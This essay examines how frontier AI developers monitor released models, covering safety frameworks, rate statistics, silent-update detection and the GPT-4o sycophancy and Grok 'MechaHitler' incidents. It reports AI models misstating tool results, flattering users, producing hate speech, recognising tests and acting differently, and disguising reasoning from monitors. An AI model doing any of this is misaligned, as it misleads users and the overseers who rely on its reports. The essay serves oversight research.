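# Monitoring frontier AI models after release: what safety frameworks promise, where they fall short, and what regulators now ask

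## What frontier safety frameworks are, and what "monitoring" can mean

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer of frontier AI models sets out how it will assess and manage severe risks from them, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on critical computer systems. Frontier models are general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones in existence, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea in 2023. Most did so voluntarily, though California law now requires large developers to write, publish and follow one.

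These documents deal mainly with the decision to release a model. Developers promise less about the months after release, and they use the one word "monitoring" for much of what they do promise.

### The parts of a framework

The vocabulary differs from company to company, but most frameworks have the same five parts: risk domains, capability thresholds, evaluations, safeguards and governance.

The risk domains are the kinds of harm the developer commits to looking for. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour. A minority also cover harms such as large-scale unlawful discrimination.

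Within a domain, the developer sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which it must strengthen its protections. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with a basic science education make and deploy a weapon of mass destruction. Evaluations test whether a model has reached a threshold. Testers try to draw out everything the model can do by removing its tendency to refuse, giving it tools and writing the best prompts they can, because a model that declines a task in a test may still perform it for a determined attacker.

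Safeguards are measures that lower the risk. Some protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from theft. Others limit what users can get from the model, through refusal training, filters or restricted access. The governance part sets out who decides, who checks the decision and how the company may change the document.

A conditional promise, which Bengio and colleagues call an if-then commitment, ties these parts together. The developer promises to add stronger security, controls on use and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices build such weapons. Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared include conditions for halting a deployment.

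Release is a natural point for the "then" to take effect. Until the model is out, the developer alone has it and can delay. Afterwards customers build products on it, and a developer that has published the weights cannot take them back. Testing once might also seem enough, because a capability evaluation tries to find the most a model can do. If skilled testers cannot get a dangerous result out of the model with its refusals removed, an ordinary user presumably cannot either, and the finding should hold until the model becomes more capable. Several companies therefore tie further testing to gains in capability. A few also test on a schedule, with quarterly evaluations at Naver and a check at least every six months at Microsoft.

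The upper bound is less certain than this argument requires. OpenAI's framework treats any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

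*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes capabilities, which are what a system can do, from propensities, which are what it tends to do. Two models may be equally able to deceive a user, while one does it in one conversation in a million and the other in one in a hundred. Even a perfect capability test would score them the same. Propensity matters little while a model lacks the dangerous ability altogether. But in 2025 several developers announced that they could no longer rule out that new models had crossed a capability threshold, and past that point safety depends heavily on how the model behaves and how well its safeguards hold.

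The science of measuring propensities is also less mature than that of measuring capabilities. Researchers increasingly measure capabilities on scales that carry over from one set of tasks to another, but *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that most propensity indicators are still simple averages of some bias or tendency.

METR's nine common elements do not include monitoring after release as a separate element, though some companies list it among their safeguards. This omission is a little unusual by the standards of older industries. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that most risk management standards include monitoring and review alongside every stage. They leave it out of their survey to keep the scope manageable.

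### From the White House to Seoul

The emphasis on release goes back to the earliest promises. On 21 July 2023 the US government announced commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In that day's fact sheet, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies commit to security testing of their systems "before their release". The full commitments, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), call for red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, for "all major public releases" of models more powerful than any then available.

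The main post-release measure is a system of bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses. The companies acknowledged that weaknesses might remain even after thorough red-teaming, and they left finding them largely to outsiders.

The first company policies followed within months. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December. Between the two, just before the first international AI Safety Summit, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which went further on this point than the White House text. It recommends that developers "monitor systems both during development and after deployment", and suggests a new risk assessment when a model gains access to tools or plugins. It covers monitoring for misuse under a separate heading, a distinction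 that many later documents blur. But the government presented all of these practices as optional.

Most of today's frameworks stem from commitments that sixteen companies signed in May 2024 at a second summit, in Seoul. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Four more companies joined later.

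The Seoul text is brief on risk after deployment. Companies will assess risks "across the AI lifecycle, including before deploying that model or system". The lifecycle presumably includes the years of use, but the sentence names only the periods before deployment, before training and during training. The verb "monitor" occurs twice. Companies will assess whether a model has breached a threshold, "including monitoring how close a model or system is to such a breach", and they will have processes to "assess and monitor the adequacy of mitigations". Because the text sets no interval or measure, a company could read either phrase as a duty to keep checking a released model, or could equally read both as satisfied by a round of tests before the next release. The duty to act is firmer, because a company must not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risk below its thresholds.

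### Four activities under one name

Bengio and colleagues describe continuous monitoring as an ongoing, automated process of "observing, analysing, and controlling AI systems in use". This definition covers at least four activities, and a company that does one of them well may not do the others at all.

One kind of monitoring is screening users' traffic for misuse. For example, if someone asks a chatbot for two hundred variations of an email that impersonates a bank, an automated filter might flag the conversation and the company might close the account. This screening helps developers cut off malicious customers, but it can miss a harmful task that someone has broken into innocent-looking steps. Because it looks for misuse by users, it can also miss a model that has started giving bad advice to people with ordinary questions.

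Another form of monitoring is reviewing what agents do. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools: it runs programs, edits files or sends messages. Suppose a company asks one to tidy a shared folder and it deletes the year's invoices. A second AI model reads the log that night and alerts an employee. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a commitment of this kind from OpenAI's framework, under which "asynchronous monitoring routines review those actions for evidence of harm". "Asynchronous" means after the fact, so the review may find damage too late to prevent it. Some developers also have a monitor read the model's written reasoning. This can expose a bad plan early, but Bengio and colleagues warn that a model trained to produce harmless-looking reasoning can learn to mislead the monitor.

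Companies also collect incident reports, such as a customer's complaint that a chatbot told her to stop taking her heart medication. These reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. But they depend on someone noticing the problem and reporting it, so the number of reports doesn't show how common a failure is, and ten complaints could reflect ten bad conversations or ten thousand.

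The remaining activity is measuring the model's own behaviour over time. Suppose that every morning a developer sends the same thousand questions, each built on a false claim, to the model exactly as the public receives it, and counts how often the model accepts the claim. If the count rises from 40 on Monday to 90 on Thursday, the developer learns within days that something has changed, even though no user has broken a rule and no one has complained. This requires a fixed probe set (the thousand questions), a definition of the behaviour and an estimate of how much the count varies by chance. The method catches only behaviours that somebody thought to define, in situations that resemble the questions.

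The four kinds of monitoring can share data. A company that logs every agent action could draw a random sample each day and publish the rate of destructive deletions, so its agent review would also serve as a measurement. Written frameworks are usually less precise. For example, the reviewers quote an item from OpenAI's framework, "prevalence of jailbreaks identified via monitoring and reports", where a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards. "Prevalence" suggests a measured rate, but the item relies on screening and reports, which count only the cases that somebody caught.

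### Why behaviour changes after release

Regular measurement matters partly because what people use can change after it is tested. The weights of a released model often stay fixed for months, but people use a system built around those weights, and developers alter that system all the time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the changes into those to the model itself, those to the surrounding system, and those to the surface through which people reach it, such as a chatbot or a programming interface.

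The system has many moving parts:

- The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives ahead of each conversation. One new sentence in it can shift the model's manner everywhere at once. The researchers behind *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* rely on this effect, using system prompts to push a model up and down a scale for a given propensity.
- New tools turn a harmless tendency into a consequential one. A model inclined to act without asking matters more once it can send email.
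- Memory feeds notes from earlier conversations into the current one, so the same question can get a different answer from the same model.
- Routing decides which model or server handles a request. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) mentions routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests.
- A change to a safeguard, such as a stricter or looser filter, alters what gets through to the user and what the service refuses.

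The way people use a model also changes, without any action by the developer. The causes of drift listed in *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) include a shift in what people ask and the loss of quality as prompts grow longer. If a developer tested a model mostly on short exchanges and people then start confiding in it for hours at a time, they will see behaviour that the tests didn't cover.

A silent model update goes further, because it replaces the weights under an unchanged name. Customers of the Chinese developer DeepSeek have been able to call a model named "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, while the company has moved that name from one version to the next. DeepSeek recorded an upgrade of this kind in its public changelog. When a company doesn't disclose such a change, its published safety tests may describe a model no longer in service, and outsiders can't easily tell. Abraham and Bucknall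 use "silent update" more broadly, for any undisclosed change that materially affects what users see, including a change to a filter.

It is hard to say how common this is. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers sent hourly queries to 189 access points run by ten providers for more than four months. They watched for shifts in the probabilities that each model assigned to its next word, and identified 37 suspected changes at seven of the providers. Two companies declined to give details when asked, though one of them, Nebius AI, said that it made changes regularly. But 34 of the 37 cases involved models with openly published weights, so the figure is little evidence about the closed models of the largest developers. The method also detects only that something has changed, not whether the model became safer or more dangerous.

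Abraham and Bucknall examined nine developers that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and found that none gave outsiders the means to match a model's response to the safety evaluation of the version that produced it. All nine offered dated or versioned names for their models, but only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently pointed to. Six had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it. The exact totals should be treated with some caution because one person did the scoring, using only public material, and a co-author then audited the evidence. The finding that no developer lets outsiders match responses to evaluations is more reliable, since the two researchers looked for counterexamples.

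Developers are better placed because they know when they change something. *RADE* (2026) suggests that after each update they rerun a fixed set of requests and count how many now lead to a different outcome, such as a refusal instead of an answer. The check would miss answers that got worse without changing the outcome, and running it only after updates would miss changes in how people use the system. It would still regularly compare the system with earlier versions, which a promise to "monitor" does not by itself guarantee.

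The same questions apply whether the promise comes from a company or a legislature: which of the four activities it covers, how often the developer must carry them out, what the developer counts, and what it must do if the number is bad.

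## What it takes to measure a released model's behaviour continuously

Continuous behavioural measurement means estimating how often a released model shows defined behaviours, at short, regular intervals and with a stated error. A developer can then say how often its model claimed last week to have finished work that it hadn't, and how far off that figure might be. The statistics are simple, but rare behaviours need more data than people tend to expect.

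### From a behaviour to a decision

The example of unfinished work is a real one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, track twenty kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's ChatGPT, and one of them is claiming to have completed a task without doing so. To measure this every week, a developer would have to do the following:

1. Define the behaviour narrowly enough that two people who read the same conversation will usually agree whether it happened. "Dishonesty" is too loose. "Says that the tests passed when no test ran" is about right.
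2. Choose the material, which can be a probe set or a random sample of real conversations.
3. Grade each response. At this scale the grader is usually another AI model with written instructions, and people check a portion of its verdicts.
4. Turn the count into a rate with a margin of error.
5. Compare the rate with a baseline from an earlier period, using the same grader and instructions.
6. Act if the rate passes a level fixed beforehand. At 0.4%, say, an engineer investigates within a day, and at 1% the company withdraws its latest update.

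Because the prompts in a probe set stay the same, a higher rate points to a change in the model or the system around it. A sample of real conversations shows what users get, but the rate can also change because users ask different things. In exam season, for instance, a chatbot may get more questions on which it tends to bluff. A developer that uses both can often tell these causes apart. If the rate rises in real conversations but stays flat on the probes, a change in what users ask is the more likely cause, though the probes may have missed the relevant situation.

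*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes swapping one model for another from drift under an unchanged name, where today's configuration may differ from the one evaluated last month. So the developer has to record the configuration along with the baseline rate, or nobody will know which change to undo if the rate changes. It also has to keep the grader constant. If it upgrades the grading model in June, it can't compare June's rate with May's until it has regraded some of May's conversations with the new grader.

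Setting the action level in advance matters because there will be reasons to wait once a result is bad. The model update may be popular, or someone may have a plausible explanation for an unusual week.

### How much data a rate needs

If the developer grades 3,000 responses and finds no case, the true rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of finding no case in n independent responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/n. With n = 3,000, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%.

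Even a rate just under 0.1% would mean nearly 100,000 bad conversations a month in a service that handles 100 million. The test responses also have to be independent. Asking thirty questions a hundred times each produces 3,000 responses, but gives little evidence of how the model would handle other questions.

Detecting a change takes more data. Suppose the rate was 0.1% last month and the developer wants to notice if it doubles to 0.2%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and it wants an 80% chance of noticing a real doubling (statisticians call this chance the power of the test). The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of responses it must grade in each period:

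n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.002, the squared term is about 7.85, the bracket is 0.002995 and the denominator is 0.000001, so n is about 23,500. Detecting a doubling from 0.01% to 0.02% would require an n ten times as large.

This covers one behaviour and one comparison. A developer that tests twenty behaviours every week at the 5% level will get about one false alarm a week even if nothing changes. Dividing the 5% by twenty keeps the risk of any false alarm each week at 5% or less, but the developer then needs about 45,000 responses per period to detect the doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%.

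All of this assumes a monitor that makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that it catches 90% of bad conversations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of good ones. If the developer runs it on 10 million conversations, of which 100 are bad, it will catch 90 of the bad ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real, and a reviewer who spent three minutes on each alarm would need about 500 hours to find the 90 bad conversations.

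False alarms distort a measured rate just as badly. Counting alarms would put the rate of bad conversations at one in 1,000 when the true rate is one in 100,000. The developer can subtract the false alarms it expects, but only if it knows the monitor's error rate very precisely. If it assumes the monitor wrongly flags 0.09% of good conversations and the real figure is 0.1%, its corrected estimate is still about twelve times too high. A second check of the flagged conversations helps much more. If that check wrongly confirms only one good conversation in a hundred, about 100 false alarms remain beside the real ones. But the second check has to make different mistakes from the first, which is doubtful if both are versions of the same model.

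### Learning from real use

Developers and others already gather a good deal of information after release, which Ziosi and colleagues sort into three kinds. Model integration and usage information covers where a model is used, by sector, country and type of product. Application usage information covers how people use those products, and its sources include activity logs and user feedback. Impact and incident information covers actual harms and wider social effects.

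No single party sees all of this. In *Safe beyond sale*, an article for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, Stein and Dunlop (2024) trace what information is available to hosts, application providers, users and affected people. If a recruitment tool runs on a general-purpose model, the cloud host may know that the tool exists, the tool's maker can see how recruiters use it, and perhaps only a rejected applicant knows that something went wrong. Ziosi and colleagues describe this monitoring as largely voluntary, fragmented and weakly standardised.

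A developer could have plenty of each kind and still not know how often its model misbehaves. Activity logs come closest because they contain the model's answers, but somebody has to sample and grade them. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) accepts that companies already measure their products constantly through clicks, retention and experiments on users, but argues that these metrics show whether a system achieves the deployer's goals, not whether, for instance, it helps users check its answers. This seems essentially right to me for any behaviour that users enjoy, since a flattering chatbot could improve every commercial metric while its advice got worse.

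Anthropic built Clio to study real conversations without having staff read them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). An AI model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. The system then drops groups that come from too few accounts, and a last check removes any description that still contains private information. On 19,476 artificial chats whose topics the researchers knew, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

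Clio mostly shows what people ask for. It exposed networks of accounts that were producing spam, though no single conversation broke a rule. It can also show how often the model refuses requests in each group of conversations, which is closer to measuring behaviour. Anthropic also used Clio to check its safety classifiers, by having a model score a random sample of conversations for how concerning they were and comparing the scores with the classifiers' results. In one group of conversations, "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes, the classifiers had flagged only 31%.

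Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviours and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released more usage statistics, but these describe the users more than the model. Ziosi and colleagues describe the statistics as high-level and anonymised.

Williams and colleagues come much closer to the standard, although their main aim is to forecast. Before a release, they take real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, delete everything after a chosen user message and have the new model write the next response. An AI grader with fixed instructions for each behaviour counts the bad responses. After the release, they run the same graders on the new model's real traffic. They used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from August 2025 to March 2026.

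When a behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the forecasts got the direction of the change right 84% of the time, but they were less reliable on its size. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 responses. In these cases, the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Across all twenty behaviours, the forecasts showed no overall advantage over assuming that the new model would behave like the old one. The researchers trace most of the largest errors to differences between their test setup and the live system, and expect to reduce them. Until they do, a developer has to measure the live system to know the actual rate.

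The last column of the table below applies the sample-size formula to counts taken after release, for four changes that Williams and colleagues measured between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses | Responses needed from each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 206.8 | about 10,600 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 35.2 | about 62,000 |
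| Presenting as true what its own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 322.3 | about 155,000 |
| Praising or assisting extremism | 0.9 | 4.6 | about 315,000 |

OpenAI's sample for GPT-5.4 held about 700,000 conversations from two weeks, more than any of these rows requires. The researchers also ran an automated search for misbehaviour that nobody had defined yet. If the search reliably finds anything that occurs at least ten times in the sample, it should catch new behaviours that appear in as few as about 0.003% of conversations, or some twenty cases on average. That assumption is generous, because the only evidence for it is one fairly common behaviour that the search would have found in an earlier model.

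Williams and colleagues examined weekly rates for the three earlier models. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more during one model's life than it changed from that model to the next. OpenAI was updating system prompts during those periods, so the researchers can't say how much of the variation came from users. Either way, people got different behaviour under the same model name, and a single test at release would have missed it. This variation also means that the sample sizes above are minimums, because the formula accounts only for random sampling error. A developer needs several weeks of normal data before it can set a sensible threshold for action.

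This research project measured GPT-5.4 over one two-week window, and none of its thresholds obliges OpenAI to fix anything. But it shows that a developer with the logs can measure a released model's behaviour.

### Automated audits

Automated audits can test a model in situations that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for in real traffic. One AI model (the auditor) invents a situation and plays the user and the tools, the model under test responds, and another model scores the transcript. Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in 2025, works this way. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, used Petri for the tests in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which compares an Anthropic model with several others.

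It is hard to infer from these rates how often a model misbehaves in real use. If a model misbehaves in 8 of 200 invented scenarios, the 4% rate applies only to those scenarios, and real users might encounter anything similar once in a million conversations. This matters less for tracking change, as long as the scenarios, auditor and scorer stay the same. Two runs are harder to compare if the auditor improvises new situations each time.

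Developers can also build tests from failures they have already seen. OpenAI did this after incidents with a long-running agent model, and reports that improving the model's performance on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. This is encouraging, though it's the company's own account. Training a model to pass a test makes that test a weaker measure of the model's behaviour, so developers should keep some tests out of training.

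### Tests from outside the company

Outsiders can test a company's models by sending them questions, even though they can't sample its conversations. The best-known early attempt is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou ran a set of benchmarks on successive versions of ChatGPT, including GPT-4. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* objects that this approach takes thousands of queries and that the versions were openly different. The study is therefore little evidence that a model drifts while its version stays fixed. The effect is much the same, though, for a customer using a general model name that moves from one version to the next.

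Repeating benchmarks is also expensive for an individual. DailyBench, a 2025 project that tested five models four times a day, ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

It is far cheaper to check whether a model has changed at all and work out later what the change means. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a method that tracks next-word probabilities, using just the letter "x" as its prompt. In laboratory tests, it could detect a single step of additional training. Checking one model every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives. But only 23% of the access points the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the necessary probabilities.

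In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes in a model using only the text of its replies. They look for prompts on which two first words are almost tied as the most likely. With the model's randomness turned down as far as possible, most prompts produce the same first word every time, but on these the word varies, and even a tiny change in the model can break the tie. The researchers find these prompts by sending random inputs three times each and keeping those that get different answers. Later they check whether the mix of answers has shifted. They tried this on 131 access points, at about a thirtieth of the cost of earlier text-only methods.

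Developers could use such an alarm too. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's responses and went undetected for weeks. The alarm will miss a shift that comes from users, and a provider that wanted to hide a change could try to recognise the test queries and return the old answers. The alarm is probably most useful as an hourly check that triggers the full behavioural tests when it detects a change.

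### Obstacles and possible replies

Privacy limits what a developer can sample. The published Clio results leave out business customers, including those whose contracts forbid Anthropic to retain their data. Williams and colleagues exclude enterprise accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, API traffic, and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The excluded traffic includes much of the professional use of AI, so a rate measured on the remaining traffic may not apply to that use.

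A probe set avoids part of the problem because it needs no customer data. A developer might also grade responses as it sends them and store only the count, if its contracts allow that. Outsiders can use public conversations instead. When Williams and colleagues started from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they started from OpenAI's recent data.

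Summaries can leak private information too. Tamkin and colleagues found no private data in the final output from 5,000 conversations, but they acknowledge that formal privacy guarantees are difficult to apply to free text, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from a system that summarises conversations. For safety investigations, Anthropic also drops the minimum group size and can link results to accounts. Stein and Dunlop worry about governments scanning people's chats, and mention that usage monitoring could be limited to high-risk industries and businesses that deploy autonomous agents. A published rate per 100,000 responses reveals much less than summaries or account-linked results, but producing it still requires someone to process the conversations.

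Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run and modify copies on their own machines, and the developer gets no logs. Companies that host the model could still sample their own traffic. Anyone with suitable hardware can also run the original and compare it with a hosted copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) provides a statistical test for this comparison, and notes that hosts have an incentive to serve smaller or compressed versions to save money. None of the proposals here offers a way to monitor modified copies that people run privately.

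Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a problem mainly for probe sets and audits. OpenAI acknowledges that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real conversations. Evaluation awareness can bias results in either direction. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* points out that a model may do things it wouldn't otherwise do if it believes its surroundings are simulated, and may behave better than usual if it recognises a test of its conduct.

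The bias may change over time, which would distort comparisons in a way that a constant bias mostly would not. In real traffic, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being evaluated at a rate of 10.3 per 100,000 responses, compared with 2.2 for GPT-5.4. A developer should therefore measure evaluation awareness alongside the behaviour. Petri has a score for this awareness. In the version reproduced in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), a model gets 10 out of 10 if it states without a hint from the auditor that it is in a safety test and explains how it knows.

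More realistic tests also help. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had an AI model imitate the responses of real tools. The imitation fooled another model 49.5% of the time when it could draw on the original conversation, the relevant code, past tool responses and read-only network access, up from 11.6% without them. Tests may not need to be perfectly realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compares test transcripts with the institute's own everyday use of a coding agent, and observes that a task that itself makes a model suspicious would also do so in real use.

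Unreliable graders are a harder problem to solve. Several of the behaviours Williams and colleagues track are visible mainly in the model's written reasoning, which future models may learn to disguise. The measured rate could then fall while the behaviour stayed the same. People who regularly graded a random sample would catch some of this, but they couldn't see intentions the model never wrote down.

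Cost is a smaller obstacle than it looks. A Clio run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so 23,500 would cost about $11.50 at the same price, though graders that reason at length cost more. Developers can also concentrate on suspicious conversations. OpenAI's LASER method uses simple classifiers and reasoning models to select the most valuable data to evaluate. To get an overall rate from such a selection, the developer also has to grade some of the unsuspicious majority and weight each group by its share of traffic. Suppose a filter marks 1% of conversations as suspicious, and the developer grades 10,000 from each group. If it finds 100 bad ones among the suspicious conversations and none among the rest, the suspicious group contributes 0.01% to the overall rate, but the rest could still contribute up to 0.03%.

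For the rarest failures, grading errors become a bigger problem than cost. A sample would need about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of including at least one failure that occurs once in 10 million. Analysing that sample would cost under $15,000 at Clio's price. But a grader that wrongly flags 0.1% of good conversations would produce about 30,000 false alarms, compared with three expected real cases.

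## Two changes in behaviour after release: GPT-4o in April 2025 and Grok in July 2025

Some failures are common enough to show up in a small sample. In April 2025, ChatGPT began to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. In July, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began to praise Hitler. Both companies tested their systems before changing them and monitored them afterwards, but the new behaviour still reached the public.

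### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI had already updated its personality and helpfulness several times under the same name. That month's update made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them regardless of the truth. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the company's two postmortems, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites an example from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations about going hungry at the request of someone posing as a person with an eating disorder.

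OpenAI trains a model by having it write answers to prompts, scoring the answers with several reward signals, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The change in behaviour came from this training. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed. Its first postmortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, that the update had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

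Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' ratings and launched the new version, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

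The launch process didn't include a test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, while tests for hallucination and deception served mainly to track progress. Staff had already been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, discouraged it. The A/B test was arguably worse than no test, because users tend to rate flattering answers highly.

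OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April, a day after starting. BusinessGhana's *Why ChatGPT became too sycophantic* recounts that users posted screenshots over the weekend of ChatGPT applauding dangerous decisions, and that chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged the problem on Sunday. By then OpenAI had also recognised the problem through its own monitoring, which included user feedback. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

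OpenAI's Preparedness Framework didn't cover the change in GPT-4o's behaviour. The company checked potentially frontier models for "preparedness risks" such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, but conceded that its review of general behaviour was less robust and less formal.

A weekly probe set could have detected the change, but possibly too late. If OpenAI had run one every Wednesday, the first run after the launch would have come a day after the rollback. Testing the candidate model before launch would have been much more useful. If the old version endorsed a plainly bad plan in 10% of test conversations and the new one in 20%, about 200 independent responses from each version would have given an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the sample-size formula given earlier. OpenAI never published the real rates, so outsiders can't tell how large the change was or how sycophantic the restored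 version remained.

Probes that counted compliments would have missed replies that encouraged a user's anger. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, so short conversations from accounts with no history could have understated the problem.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even on qualitative evidence alone. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. These changes are sensible, and the first two address the mistake. But nearly all of them concern the next launch, and none commits OpenAI to measuring sycophancy at regular intervals once a model is in use.

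### Grok's sixteen hours

xAI's failure began with instructions rather than training. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update to code upstream of the @grok account on X added a set of old instructions to those the model received. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes most of the company's explanation. xAI ran experiments to find out which lines were responsible, and blamed three of them. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone and context of a post and to reply like a human, keeping the exchange engaging.

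xAI concluded that the instructions led Grok to prioritise consistency with the thread over responding responsibly or refusing. When a thread was full of hate speech, Grok copied the tone of earlier posts and added more hate speech, though in an ordinary thread the same instructions might only have made it slightly ruder. The instructions don't fully explain the behaviour, since Engadget reports that some replies contained unprompted Nazi references. At one point Grok called itself "MechaHitler".

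xAI's full statement, which the web page *Groks instructies* reproduces, says that technical staff monitor @grok and that feedback from users is a significant help. The company observed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and disabled @grok at about 3:13 p.m., some sixteen hours after the update. It isn't clear that its staff noticed first. That same day the Grok account referred to xAI "being made aware of the content" and thanked X's millions of users for helping it identify problems quickly, in a post quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025).

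Grok's behaviour may also have been changing for longer than the sixteen hours. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI updated Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. By the morning of 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) had reported complaints about changed instructions that told Grok to assume the media were biased. xAI's account covers only the later, accidental change.

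xAI said the faulty update was independent of the underlying language model, but on 12 July Musk wrote that he had spent hours on the system prompt and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reproduces the post). Both statements could be partly right. xAI's experiments may show that the old instructions triggered the behaviour, but a model with different training might have handled the same instructions better.

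xAI had only a draft framework in July 2025, which concentrated on malicious use and loss of control, so extremist posts by its own chatbot fell outside it. The company did have a more specific promise to keep. In May, Grok had engaged in Holocaust denial after what xAI called an "unauthorized modification", and xAI had said it would add checks so that nobody could change the prompts without review. Members of the US Congress asked which checks it had actually introduced, in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by the office of Senator Hickenlooper. Even a diligent review of prompt edits might have missed the July failure, because the instructions arrived through a code update.

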